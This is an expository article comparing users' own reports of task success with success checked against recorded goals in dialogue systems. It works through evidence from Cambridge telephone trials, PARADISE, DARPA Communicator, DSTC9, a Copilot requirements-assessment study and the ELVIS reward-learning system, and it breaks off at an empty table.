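# Perceived and objective task success in dialogue systems

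## Two ways to decide whether a dialogue succeeded

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a person complete a specific task through conversation, such as finding a hotel, checking a bus time or booking a flight. Unlike a chat system, which only has to reply sensibly, it can succeed or fail at the task. Developers need to know whether each conversation succeeded so they can compare systems and train those that learn from their own conversations.

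Builders can decide whether a dialogue succeeded by asking the user, or by writing the task down in advance and checking what the system delivered against it. The two results often differ, mostly because users report success even when part of the written task was left undone.

Much of the evidence comes from telephone systems that engineers at the University of Cambridge built to give out restaurant information. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) describe a typical one in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*. Its database holds six attributes for each of about 150 venues in the city. The caller can state the food type, area and price range as constraints to narrow the search, and can request the phone number, address and postcode once the system has offered a venue. A task is a set of constraints plus a list of details to obtain. Gašić, Jurčíček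 and colleagues used a database of about 400 venues in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*. In one of their tasks, the caller had to find a pub that allows children and has a television, and get its address, phone number and postcode.

A dialogue may fail because the system misheard a word rather than because it chose a bad reply. A speech recogniser turns the caller's speech into words, and a decoder turns those words into a formal request for the database. Both make mistakes. In one call that Su and colleagues print, the recogniser's best guess at a question was "What is the pub called for free you any?" The words "post code" appeared only in its fifth guess, though the decoder still arrived at a request for the postcode. Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues, in *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk*, report word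 error rates above 50% in two trials. The rates were this high largely because the recogniser's acoustic model was trained on high-quality audio, while the callers were on the telephone. Retraining on the new recordings later cut the rate to about 20%.

### Checking against a recorded goal

Objective success means that the system delivered what the recorded goal required, as computed from logs, a form or a database. The recorded goal is the task as someone wrote it down before or during the dialogue. Researchers have defined objective success precisely in several ways, which can produce different results for the same call.

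The strictest version requires an exact match with the assigned task. Gašić and colleagues call this full completion, which means the system has to name a venue that meets every constraint and supply every detail on the list. Their looser measure, partial completion, requires only that the system name a matching venue.

Jurčíček and colleagues kept the strict standard but computed it twice, once against the goal they had assigned and once against a goal inferred from the call. To infer the goal, a program collects the constraints the caller stated and the details the caller requested from the log, then scores the system on those. If the caller changes his mind during the call, the program adds a new goal for the system to satisfy. The researchers wanted this second measure because callers don't always follow their assigned goals. A caller may forget to mention a constraint or ask for the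 postcode, and the assigned-goal measure then penalises the system even if all its replies were appropriate. However, the inferred goal leaves out anything the caller wanted but never mentioned.

These measures all return a yes or a no. PARADISE, an evaluation framework by Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T Labs, instead measures how much of the task information was conveyed correctly. It represents a task as a list of attributes with their correct values. In one example with four values, the caller wants to travel from Torino to Milano in the evening and has to learn the 8 p.m. departure time from the system. This list, the "scenario key", is the recorded goal. After the call, an evaluator compares it with the values that the caller and system conveyed to each other. This score doesn't depend on how they conveyed the values. Two sample dialogues both match the key completely, although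 one takes 23 utterances, with a separate confirmation for nearly every item, and the other takes 10.

Over a batch of dialogues, the framework's measure of task success is the kappa statistic:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of values that agree with the key, and P(E) is the proportion that would agree by chance. The usual estimate of P(E) comes from the keys themselves:

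P(E) = Σ (tᵢ / T)²

Here tᵢ is the number of times value i occurs in the keys and T is the total number of values. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Walker and colleagues give an example with invented figures for 100 train enquiries, each with four attributes. P(A) is 0.795 and P(E) is 0.079, so kappa is 0.777.

The correction hardly changes the score in that example, but it can matter a good deal. If a task consisted only of choosing between "morning" and "evening", with both equally common, a system that guessed at random would be right about half the time, and the same raw agreement of 0.795 would yield a kappa of only 0.59. Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, evaluators can use it to compare systems whose tasks differ in difficulty. The result does depend on how the evaluator groups the values. For the departure city alone, P(E)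 rises to 0.265 and kappa falls to 0.70, and Walker and colleagues warn that putting all attributes into a single table can inflate the score. They also concede that kappa does not measure the quality of a solution, so a slow local train counts as much as an express if both match the key.

### Asking the user

Perceived success is the user's own answer, usually yes or no, to whether the task was completed. The Cambridge researchers often asked, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" In Gašić and colleagues' experiment, callers instead pressed 1 if they believed they had completed the assigned task and 0 if they did not. The two questions differ slightly, because by the end of the call a caller may be looking for less than the task sheet listed. The second question is about the task on the sheet, but a caller who has forgotten part of it can sincerely give a wrong answer.

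User satisfaction is broader than perceived success. *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems*, by Walker, Litman and colleagues, describes it as an attempt to capture how usable people find a system, normally through a multiple-choice questionnaire covering a range of features. The DARPA Communicator programme, a US government project on spoken travel planning, collected both measures. *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, by Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues (2002), reports that callers completed a survey after each call, from which the evaluators derived a satisfaction score between 5 and 25. Perceived completion was a separate item. In the survey list held by the Linguistic Data Consortium, callers could answer that the task was not complete or that the air travel was complete, and partway through the data collection a third answer became available for air, hotel and car together.

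In the Communicator results, user satisfaction was only loosely related to task completion. Walker and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict satisfaction from features of each call, including a completion score based partly on the caller's own report. In the 2001 data, call length carried more weight than completion (−0.44 against 0.32), and the model accounted for 27% of the variation in satisfaction. In the 2000 data, completion carried the most weight, but the model still accounted for only 38%. A caller can get the right flight and still dislike the call, so a finding about satisfaction may not hold for perceived success.

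### One dialogue, two verdicts

With perceived and objective success side by side, every dialogue falls into one of four cells.

| | Recorded goal met | Recorded goal not met |
|---|---|---|
| **User reports success** | Both verdicts: success | False success report |
| **User reports failure** | False failure report | Both verdicts: failure |

"False" in this table means only that the user's report does not match the recorded goal. It does not indicate which of the two better reflects what happened, and the short dialogue that Su and colleagues use as their opening example shows why it shouldn't.

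The task sheet told the caller to ask for an expensive restaurant serving English food and to request its phone number and address. He asked for one, and the system offered Cote, which fits both constraints. He asked for the phone number, received it and hung up without asking for the address. The dialogue is a failure against the recorded goal because the system did not give the address. But the caller had received everything he asked for and reported success, so the dialogue belongs in the top right cell, as a false success report.

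Of the objective measures, only an exact match with the assigned task makes this call an outright failure. The call passes on partial completion because Cote matches the constraints, and on the inferred goal because the caller never requested an address. A PARADISE-style count of attributes would credit the food type, price range and phone number and find only the address missing.

The Cambridge group knew about this difficulty. In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) count a dialogue as successful if the system provides all the information the user asked for, about a venue that meets the user's constraints. The Cote dialogue meets that definition. They add that the meaning of "success" is ambiguous for a dialogue, and say that in 20% or more of calls, paid users stray from the assigned goal and so cause a recorded failure. A strict objective measure is still useful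 because it ensures that paid callers test the system properly, as Su, Gašić and Young (2018) point out in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*. If a caller never asks for an address, the call gives no evidence about whether the system can respond to that request.

### From a verdict to a reward

When a system learns from verdicts on its dialogues, a disputed verdict changes what the system does next time, as well as shifting a percentage in an evaluator's table of results. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each point in a call, the system estimates what the caller wants, usually as a set of probabilities because the speech recogniser may have made mistakes. A rule called the policy maps that estimate to an action, such as asking for the price range, confirming the area or offering a venue. The program receives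 a number, the reward, for how the dialogue went, and adjusts the policy to increase future rewards. Most of the reward information arrives only at the end of the call, so the learning algorithm has to work out which earlier actions deserve credit. It commonly does this by estimating, for each situation and possible action, the total reward to expect from there until the end of the dialogue.

Su and colleagues in 2015, like several other papers from the group, set the total for a dialogue as

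R = 20 × 1(success) − N

where 1(success) equals 1 for a successful dialogue and 0 for a failed one, and N is the number of turns. A turn is one exchange, consisting of a system utterance and a user utterance. The deduction of one point per turn encourages short calls, and the 20 points encourage calls that work.

The Cote dialogue has three such exchanges, plus a closing goodbye from the system. The reward is 20 − 3 = 17 if success is judged by the user's report, but 0 − 3 = −3 if the same dialogue is judged by the recorded goal. (Counting the goodbye as a fourth turn makes the figures 16 and −4.) Su and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that dialogues of this kind typically take six or seven turns, so an ordinary success has a reward of 13 or 14, and the 20-point gap is far larger than the typical penalty for length. After a reward of −3, a policy trained on such rewards would lower its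 estimated value of the actions it had just taken, including the offer of a suitable restaurant and the correct answer about the phone number. After a reward of 17, it would raise that estimate.

One way to avoid the dispute is to replace people with a simulated user, a program that plays the caller. The program draws a goal at random at the start of each dialogue, and because the goal is known exactly, so is whether the dialogue succeeded. In the version that Su and colleagues used, the simulated user also conveys every part of its goal, so a recorded failure means that the system fell short. Simulated users can also hold far more dialogues than people can. Gašić and colleagues estimate that conventional learning algorithms for this type of system need around 100,000 dialogues, too many to hold with people, although their own algorithm learned a usable policy from a few hundred live calls.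 However, a simulator is expensive to build, and it may not behave like real callers.

Outside the laboratory, there is normally no record of the user's goal. Nobody has assigned the caller a task, and he may be the only one who knows what he wants. In their survey of evaluation methods, Walker and colleagues therefore treat task success as an objective measure when users' goals are well defined at the start, as in a controlled experiment, whereas in a field study someone has to judge whether the user accomplished the task. The goal can in principle be inferred from the log, but Jurčíček and colleagues paid workers to transcribe the recordings before their program inferred any goals, and a transcript doesn't include wishes the caller never voiced. The operator can also ask the caller, but this is intrusive, and Su and colleagues observe that callers often hang up as soon as they have the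 information they need.

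## How often users and the recorded goal disagree

The most complete count of false reports comes from the 2011 Cambridge telephone trial, in which Gašić and colleagues checked the user's report of success or failure on each call against the recorded goal. Other researchers have mostly published only the overall rates of perceived and objective success, or asked users for a rating instead of a yes or no.

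### The Cambridge telephone trial

The trial ran for 24 days with 252 callers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each caller could take on up to 40 randomly generated tasks. They made 2,960 calls that ended with a verdict, about 12 per caller. The system began by choosing its actions at random and adjusted its policy after every call, using the caller's verdict to compute the reward.

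Gašić and colleagues describe the key-press question as asking whether callers were "satisfied". A caller who took the word in its everyday sense may have judged how the call went instead of whether the task was fully completed, which was the objective measure.

The researchers also had verdicts from two smaller trials, one of 114 calls to a system that kept the random policy and one of 466 calls to a system that had already learned its policy from a simulated user. When they compared the three systems, speech recognition quality was similar, with word error rates of 25% for the random policy, 23% for on-line learning and 21% for the simulator-trained policy.

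The paper prints two calls that give an idea of how much the system changed. On 29 May, early in the trial, a caller asked for a pub with a television and the system offered the Avery. When the caller asked whether it allowed children, the system replied with the phone number. It ended the call by saying that the caller was looking for a French restaurant. On 4 June another call led to the same pub, but the system confirmed that it allowed children and had a television, then gave the address, phone number and postcode on request. The paper presents the first call as unsuccessful, yet it would count as a success under partial completion, because the Avery fits both of the caller's constraints.

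The full results for the three policies were as follows.

| | Random policy | Policy learned on-line | Policy learned from a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| User reported success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Recorded goal fully met | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Success reported, when the goal was met | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Success reported, when the goal was not met | 26% | 57% | 68% |

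In dialogues that fell short of the recorded goal, callers reported success more often as the policy improved, from 26% of the time with the random policy to 57% with the policy learned on-line and 68% with the simulator-trained policy. In dialogues that met the goal, they reported failure 20%, 6% and 6% of the time, respectively.

These rates are shares of different groups of calls, so counts are easier to compare. Out of every 100 calls, the system that learned on-line met the recorded goal in 53.8 and fell short in 46.2. Callers reported success in 57% of the calls that fell short, or about 26, and failure in 6% of the calls that met the goal, or about 3. The callers' reports therefore differ from the recorded result in roughly 30 calls out of 100, and almost nine in ten of those disagreements are false reports of success.

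A separate count in the paper gives nearly the same total. For a later experiment, Gašić and colleagues took 1,952 dialogues and kept the 1,362 in which the caller's verdict matched full completion. The verdicts differed in the other 590, or 30%.

The same arithmetic for all three policies gives these counts per 100 dialogues.

| Per 100 dialogues (rounded) | Random policy | Policy learned on-line | Policy learned from a simulated user |
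|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts: success | 14 | 51 | 60 |
| False success report | 21 | 26 | 25 |
| False failure report | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both verdicts: failure | 61 | 20 | 12 |

The published rates are rounded, so these counts are accurate only to about one call in 100. For the simulator-trained policy, for example, the counts give a caller-reported success rate of 84.6%, but the published rate is 85.7%.

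The number of false success reports per 100 calls varies much less than the share of incomplete dialogues that callers reported as successful. Callers were much more likely to report success after an incomplete dialogue when the policy was trained, but trained policies left dialogues incomplete less often, so the two changes largely cancel out. The number per 100 calls is more useful for estimating how many training dialogues have a disputed reward, and the share of incomplete dialogues is more useful for judging how well callers notice that a task is incomplete.

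Anyone who has only the callers' reports needs to know how often the recorded goal contradicts them. With the policy learned on-line, about 34% of reported successes were incomplete by the strict standard, while about 14% of reported failures were complete, so reports of failure were more reliable in that trial. This may not hold for a better system. As more dialogues are completed, fewer callers report failure, and even a low rate of false failure reports can make up a large share of those that remain. With the simulator-trained policy, about a quarter of reported failures were complete.

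Some of these figures rest on few calls. The random policy completed only about 20 dialogues, so its 20% rate of false failure reports amounts to about four calls. The on-line figures come from many more calls, but they average over a policy that changed after every call, from close to useless to usually successful. The 2,960 verdicts also come from only 252 people, some of whom may have been consistently generous or strict.

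Disagreement also depends on the objective measure used. Every call that meets the full standard also meets the partial one, so switching to partial completion could only reduce the number of false success reports and increase the number of false failure reports. Gašić and colleagues plot the partial completion rate over the trial but compare callers' verdicts only with full completion. If naming a suitable venue is enough for success, the figure of 26 in 100 is an upper limit for that trial.

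### Text systems with a database check

If an experimenter publishes only the two overall success rates, subtracting one from the other does not give the number of disagreements. In the on-line Cambridge trial the difference is 76.9 − 53.8, or 23.1 points, although the verdicts differ in about 30 calls out of 100. The 3 false failure reports have cancelled 3 of the 26 false success reports. In general,

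rate of reported success − rate of objective success = false success reports − false failure reports

with all four terms as shares of all dialogues. The difference sets a minimum for false success reports and leaves the total open. Two verdicts could have identical overall rates and still disagree on many individual dialogues.

The ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge, a competition between research teams, avoided this problem by making the user's verdict part of the database-checked one. In one of its tasks, teams submitted text systems that could find and book hotels, restaurants and trains. *A Hybrid Task-Oriented Dialog System with Domain and Task Adaptive Pretraining* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes the human evaluation. The organisers recruited Mechanical Turk workers, gave them a predefined goal, and asked them to chat with a system and judge whether it had accomplished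 the task. Success without the database check is the worker's judgement alone, while success with the check also requires a match with the database.

Because the second measure includes the first, subtracting one from the other gives the false success reports directly, if the database is the standard. Kulhánek, Hudeček and colleagues (2021), who entered their own system, report results for three systems in *AuGPT*. The last two rows below are calculated from their figures.

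| | Baseline | Kulhánek and colleagues' system | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker reported success | 82.4% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Worker reported success and database check passed | 56.8% | 62.0% | 70.2% |
| Reported success but check failed | 25.6% | 20.6% | 9.2% |
| Share of success reports that failed the check | 31% | 25% | 12% |

The workers marked these systems almost equally and put the winner last. With the database check added, the winner leads the baseline by more than 13 points. The organisers ranked the systems by the average of the success rates with and without this check, which was 74.8% for the winner, 72.3% for Kulhánek and colleagues' system and 69.6% for the baseline.

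The bottom row is the closest available match to the Cambridge figures, where the corresponding shares were about 34% for the policy learned on-line and 29% for the simulator-trained one. Both sets of users were Mechanical Turk workers with assigned goals, but the standards were different. A Cambridge dialogue counted as incomplete if the system never supplied a detail on the task sheet, even if the caller forgot to ask for it. A database match checks whether the information in the conversation was real. This matters a good deal for systems built on language models, which Kulhánek and colleagues warn can produce words with no relation to the database. The similar percentages may therefore reflect different kinds of failure.

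The challenge results also omit false failure reports, because a dialogue that a worker marked as a failure counted as a failure on both measures, whatever the database contained. There is some reason to think such cases occurred. Zhang and colleagues, whose system tied for first place, describe a train booking that their system made correctly but reported in too little detail to convince the user. Some users then asked further questions to confirm the booking, which could disrupt the dialogue. The team added rules that restated the departure, destination, time and price after a booking, and they credit the module containing these rules with a large improvement in the human evaluation.

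Kulhánek and colleagues found a similar gap without human judges when they ran their system through 1,000 conversations with a simulated user. The completion rate, which is the share of dialogues in which all the user's requests were met, was 89.4%. The success rate, which requires the correct entities and a valid booking where the user asked for one, was 60.1%. The human workers gave a variant of the same system 82.6% without the database check and 62.0% with it. The comparison is loose, but in both cases the system scored much higher on whether the user had been served than on whether the information was correct.

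Even a perfect operator might not eliminate disagreement, because recorded goals also contain errors. The challenge's training data, MultiWOZ, is a collection of conversations between people. When Kulhánek and colleagues kept only the dialogues whose annotated goal was consistent with the turn-by-turn annotations, they lost about 30% of the training data. They also list the human operators' scores on a measure of whether the operator supplied all the requested information, which were 82.7% on one version of the data and 79.1% on a corrected version. About one dialogue in five therefore fell short of the recorded standard even with a human operator.

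### Travel planning by telephone

The DARPA Communicator trials of 2000 and 2001 are the main independent test with spoken systems, and their users had more reason to care about the result. *Effects of Word Error Rate in the DARPA Communicator Data*, by Sanders, Le and Garofolo, describes paid participants who planned both invented and real trips. The 2000 design called for 72 people to make nine calls each, seven for invented trips and two for trips they were actually going to take. About 200 frequent travellers took part in 2001. Some made four calls, all for real trips, and others were assigned ten calls, four of them for real trips.

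A human expert checked callers' questionnaire answers by reading each transcript and deciding whether the caller had completed the task. This standard is looser than the Cambridge one because real trips had no assigned scenario, so the expert had to work out the goal from the conversation. It is also closer to use outside the laboratory.

Sanders and colleagues fitted straight lines relating the speech recognizer's word error rate to perceived completion, as reported by callers, and annotated completion, as judged by an expert. In the 2000 data, a rise of 10 percentage points in word error rate was associated with a fall of 8.4 points in perceived completion and 9.1 points in annotated completion. In the 2001 data, the falls were 4.7 and 6.7 points. Perceived completion thus fell more slowly than annotated completion as recognition got worse, and the two measures differed mostly in calls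 with many errors.

The 2001 slopes differ by 2 points for every 10 points of word errors, so the fitted gap between the caller's and the expert's completion rates changes by about 10 points between a call with 10% word errors and one with 60%. But the median word error rate that year was 17.3%, and four calls in five were below 35%.

The evidence for a difference in slope is weaker than Sanders and colleagues suggest. They state that the annotated slope is steeper in both years at the 95% confidence level, but their intervals for 2000 largely overlap, at 6.7 to 10 points for perceived completion and 7.2 to 11.1 for annotated completion. The 2001 intervals, 3.7 to 5.7 and 5.6 to 7.8, barely overlap.

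The instructions on the 2001 questionnaire were wrong for the first several weeks, so the researchers replaced callers' answers from that period with the expert's verdict. The two measures therefore match on all of those calls, and the published data probably understate how much callers and experts disagreed that year.

These results point in the same direction as the Cambridge finding, at least for calls with poor recognition, but they do not provide a comparable rate. Sanders and colleagues report slopes rather than the number of calls in each of the four cells, and a difference between slopes is again a net figure. They also do not separate real trips from hypothetical ones, so their results do not show whether callers planning a real trip reported success more accurately than callers following a scenario.

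### Ratings after failed tasks

Usability researchers have much larger collections of outcomes paired with users' opinions, but the opinions are ratings of satisfaction or ease. Sauro's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* analyses 19,576 attempts at 677 tasks from usability tests, in which people attempt set tasks with a product while researchers record whether they succeed. Users failed 5,594 times. They gave the highest possible rating after 14% of those failures, and at least 70% of the maximum after about a third.

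The 14% is not directly comparable with the 57% from Cambridge, because a rating of ease does not show whether users think they succeeded. Someone can know that they failed and still rate the task as easy, and someone who succeeded may withhold the top score. Only 27% of successful attempts received it. The rating scale also matters. After a failure, 18% of ratings on seven-point scales were at the maximum, compared with 9% on five-point scales, though the two sets of ratings came from different tests.

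Among users who gave the top score, 17% had failed the task, and among those who gave the lowest score, 22% had succeeded. Extreme ratings therefore mismatched the outcome at roughly similar rates, whereas in the Cambridge data a report of success was much more likely to be contradicted than a report of failure. Sauro suggests that people who fail without noticing account for many of the high scores. Those scores would in effect be false reports of success, but a rating alone doesn't show whether the user missed the failure or noticed it and didn't mind.

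### Programmers and a language-model assistant

Users of a language-model assistant often ask for an analysis that no database can confirm. For example, in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) asked programmers to use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running OpenAI's gpt-5.1-codex-max, to judge whether a medical records system complied with HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. NFR stands for non-functional requirement, a property that a whole program should have, such as keeping patient data intact, rather than a single thing it should do.

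Two experts first agreed on answers for 148 requirements, to serve as the recorded standard. Each answer included how far the program satisfied the requirement, on a four-level scale from "Satisfied" to "Denied", the reasoning behind that level, and the relevant places in the code. Each participant then received 10 requirements, questioned the assistant about them over several turns, and rated its final answers from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"). The researchers recruited 49 people, including 8 in a pilot, and kept the results of 34.

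The participants were very largely content with the answers.

| | Participants who agreed or strongly agreed | Score against the experts' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Level of satisfaction | 91% | 0.381 (F1) |
| Reasoning | 94% | 0.520 (BERTScore F1) |
| Location in the code | 94% | 0.203 (F1) |

An F1 score combines precision, the share of the assistant's answers that were right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it found. The maximum is 1, and assigning the four levels at random would give about 0.25, so 0.381 is modestly better than guessing. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, so a score of 0.520 does not mean that 52% of the explanations were correct.

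The mean F1 score that Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues report for code location seems too high. They give a mean precision of 0.151 and a mean recall of 0.142, so the mean F1 cannot exceed about 0.147 if all three averages cover the same requirements. Performance was poor whether or not the reported score is correct.

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues give an example in the slides for their August 2026 conference talk. One requirement was that the program should have procedures for creating passwords. The assistant confused this with resetting passwords and cited the reset code as evidence. The participant who rated this answer chose "strongly agree".

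How often this happened is uncertain, because the published results do not report participants' ratings separately for right and wrong answers. The subtraction rule from the earlier studies gives a rough minimum. The assistant's average recall over the four levels was 0.418, which suggests that it picked the right level in about 42% of cases, although this is only an approximation if some levels were much more common than others. Participants agreed with 91% of its choices, so they would have agreed with a wrong level in at least 49% of cases. The same rule gives a minimum of 23% for the on-line Cambridge trial.

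That comparison is weak evidence. The Cambridge callers reported whether they had completed a task, while these programmers said whether they agreed with an assessment. An assistant's answer of "Weakly Satisfied" counted as wrong if the experts had chosen "Satisfied", though a reasonable person might agree with either. The programmers needed a degree in computer science or mathematics and a job related to software engineering, but no knowledge of HIPAA, so they had less to check the answer against than a caller with a task sheet. The selection of data may also have raised the level of agreement. Responses were removed for several reasons, including that the dialogue lacked one of the three outputs, which is the kind of failure a participant could most easily have noticed.

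Participants also completed a satisfaction survey based on PARADISE, with an average score of 31.26 out of 40. The researchers tested whether 21 features of the dialogues predicted this score, removing the least significant one at a time until three remained. Satisfaction was lower when the assistant's replies were longer and when it gave information in more turns, and higher when it took the initiative more often. Task success, the sum of the three accuracy scores, was the last feature removed, with a p-value of 0.134. In their slides, Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that whether the system was right did not predict satisfaction.

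With only 32 dialogues in the model, a p-value of 0.134 is weak evidence that accuracy made no difference. Task success also varied fairly little between dialogues. It could reach 3, but it averaged 0.95 and never rose above 1.80, so participants hardly ever saw an assistant that was mostly right. We cannot tell from these data whether they would have been more satisfied with one.

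## The case for rewarding what users report

When a caller reports success on a call that missed the recorded goal, the system's designers have to decide whether the system should learn from the caller's report or from the recorded goal. One argument for using the report is that only the caller knows what the call was for, whereas a task sheet is an experimenter's guess at what somebody might want. For example, someone who calls to check for a message about a meeting may get what they needed by learning that there isn't one, but the call would fail a checklist that requires a time and a room.

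A system that learns from users' reports, as the Cambridge telephone system of 2011 did, can also keep learning after it goes into service, for as long as people are willing to report. Real users don't come with task sheets, so a system that can learn only from recorded goals has to stop learning at that point or continue with paid callers who have invented needs.

The third argument is that a service exists to satisfy its users. Walker and colleagues built the PARADISE framework on this premise. Its one overall objective is to maximise user satisfaction. Task success and dialogue costs, such as length, matter because they contribute to that satisfaction.

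These arguments support different signals. Users know what they needed, which is a reason to trust their yes-or-no answer about whether the task was completed, while the purpose of the service is a reason to reward satisfaction. An early system called ELVIS used both signals.

### How ELVIS learned from its callers

ELVIS, the Email Voice Interactive System, was an AT&T program that read people their email over the telephone. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, describes how it learned to make three choices whose best answers were not obvious in advance:

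- It could lead the caller through a menu (system initiative) or wait for the caller to say what he wanted (mixed initiative).
- It could summarise a folder by both sender and subject, pick whichever of the two was more informative, or ask the caller which to use.
- When several messages matched a request, it could start reading the first, only list them, or list them and tell the caller what to say to choose one.

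For training, 73 people made three calls each, or 219 in total, while ELVIS tried out the options at random. Each call contained two small tasks. In one, the caller had to find out when and where a meeting was from a message sent by Kim, which gave 10:00 in room 2D516. After the call, the caller stated on a web form whether he had completed the task, wrote down the facts he had obtained, and answered a satisfaction survey. Walker added up the survey answers to give a score between 8 and 40. (She lists nine questions, although that range fits eight.)

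Walker could have scored task success objectively by comparing the facts callers wrote down with the right answers and computing kappa, a chance-corrected measure. She explains in a footnote that she used the caller's yes-or-no answer instead because earlier results had indicated that it better predicted overall satisfaction. A caller who wrote down the wrong room but answered "yes" therefore counted as a success.

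Walker then used linear regression to find the combination of measures that best predicted the satisfaction score. Four measures made a significant contribution:

Performance = 0.27 × Comp + 0.54 × MRS − 0.09 × BargeIn% + 0.15 × Rejection%

Comp is the caller's report of completion, with yes as 1 and no as 0. MRS, the mean recognition score, reflects how much of the caller's meaning the system understood, as checked by hand against the recordings. BargeIn% is the rate at which callers interrupted the system, and Rejection% is the rate at which the system said it had not understood. Walker first converted each measure to standard deviations from its mean, so the weights are directly comparable. The positive weight on rejections looks odd, but the recognition score already accounts for them, so the two measures overlap.

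The function accounted for 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and for an average of 38% in calls not used to fit it. Engelbrecht and Möller (2007), in *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments*, note that PARADISE models usually account for rather little of this variation.

Each call's value on this function became its reward. With 85% of training callers answering yes, a yes instead of a no was worth about 0.76, as much as an improvement of 1.4 standard deviations in recognition. The learning algorithm worked backwards from this final reward, estimating the value U of taking action a in situation S as

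U(a, S) = Σ P(S′ | S, a) × max U(a′, S′)

Here P(S′ | S, a) is the probability, estimated from the logs, that action a in situation S leads to situation S′. The maximum is the value of the best action available in S′, and the sum is over all the situations that could follow. The algorithm repeated the calculation until the values almost stopped changing. Walker distinguished only 18 situations to reduce the number of calls needed, but these still allowed more than a million policies.

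The policy with the highest estimated value was to lead the caller, start reading the first matching message, and give a full summary at the beginning of the call and shorter ones later. The choice of summary depended on the caller's progress on the assigned task. ELVIS would not have this information outside the experiment, so Walker tested a version that always gave the shorter summaries.

### What the test showed

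Six new callers did the same tasks with the learned policy, making 18 calls. The table compares their averages with those from training.

| Average per call | Training, system initiative | Training, mixed initiative | All training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller reported completion | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 28.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
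| Interruption rate | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Rejection rate | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| User turns | 21.5 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Length in seconds | 339 | 296 | 312 | 369 |

At least one of the training figures for interruptions must be wrong, since 0.18 cannot be the average of 0.08 and 0.09.

Satisfaction rose by 4.2 points, which Walker reports as statistically significant (p = 0.047). She reports no significant result for perceived completion, and the sample was too small to show much. A rate of 0.94 means 17 calls out of 18. If the true rate had stayed at 0.85, 18 independent calls would still have produced at least 17 reports of completion about 22% of the time.

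The improvement in satisfaction is evidence that the learned policy pleased its callers, but the comparison is with a system that chose at random. Training callers who happened to get system initiative averaged 28.9, so 1.4 of the 4.2 points could have come from that choice alone. The other 2.8 points are harder to explain because, according to the fitted function, the test group should have been slightly less satisfied than those callers. They reported completion slightly more often, but the system understood them less well and they interrupted it more. Perhaps the reading and summary choices pleased them in ways not included in the function, or perhaps these six people were generous raters.

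Perceived completion also had little effect on the choice of initiative. In training, the rates of reported completion under system and mixed initiative differed by 0.07, which changes the reward by about 0.05. The difference in recognition changes it by at least 0.22, even if recognition scores were as widely spread as their average allows. Most of the advantage of system initiative therefore came from recognition scores, which someone had checked against recordings. ELVIS shows that a system can learn from a model of user satisfaction, but it is weak evidence for using perceived success by itself as a reward.

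We also cannot tell whether the learned policy got more callers the right information. The callers had written down what they found out, but the published results include no objective success rate for training or testing.

### Which measure predicts satisfaction better

Walker used perceived completion because of the earlier finding about satisfaction. Her group had data for comparing perceived and objective success from two systems, ELVIS and a train timetable system called TOOT. *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1998) explains that users of both systems said whether they had completed the task and then wrote down the facts they had obtained. The researchers computed kappa from those facts and the system's log of what the user had asked for.

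*Towards Developing General Models of Usability with PARADISE* (Walker, Kamm and Litman, 2000) fitted models of satisfaction to data from three spoken systems and found that the models generalised well from one system to another. Walker cites this work as some evidence that the ELVIS reward might suit other systems. The finding supports predicting satisfaction from features of a call, but a model can generalise across systems even if users are wrong about having completed their tasks.

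A later study, Hajdinjak and Mihelič's *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, found that neither measure was consistently better. It reports two experiments with a telephone weather service, with 76 and 68 users. In both, a person secretly did the speech understanding, so recognition errors could not dominate the users' opinions. That person also decided how to respond in the first experiment, while a program did so in the second.

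In the first experiment, perceived completion significantly predicted overall satisfaction, but the procedure for simplifying the model then removed it. It stayed, with a weight of 0.21, in a second model that predicted only the four survey answers that Hajdinjak and Mihelič thought reflected how well the dialogue was managed. In the second experiment, both models included kappa instead, with weights of 0.18 and 0.35, and perceived completion did not significantly predict the four answers.

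This is an imperfect test of Walker's finding. Kappa reflected the hidden operator's typing errors and unauthorised corrections, and it averaged 0.94 and 0.98 in the two experiments, so there was hardly any failure to detect. Hajdinjak and Mihelič also removed about 10% of the observations as outliers, which raised the explained variation in overall satisfaction from 44% to 58% in the first experiment and from 18% to 26% in the second. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the advantage of perceived success as a general rule.

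### Two answers from the same person

Even if perceived success always predicted satisfaction better, it might not be the more accurate measure of success. In the AT&T experiments, each caller reported completion and rated the system on the same form and within minutes. A caller who liked the voice or was in a good mood might be more likely both to report completion and to give high ratings. That would strengthen the correlation between the two answers without making the room number any more likely to be right.

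An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose actual success and the caller's general impression vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Satisfaction is the sum of the two plus random noise with a variance of 1. The completion report is the sum of success and impression, while the objective score is actual success plus measurement error with a variance of 0.25. The correlations are then as follows.

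| | With satisfaction | With actual success |
|---|---|---|
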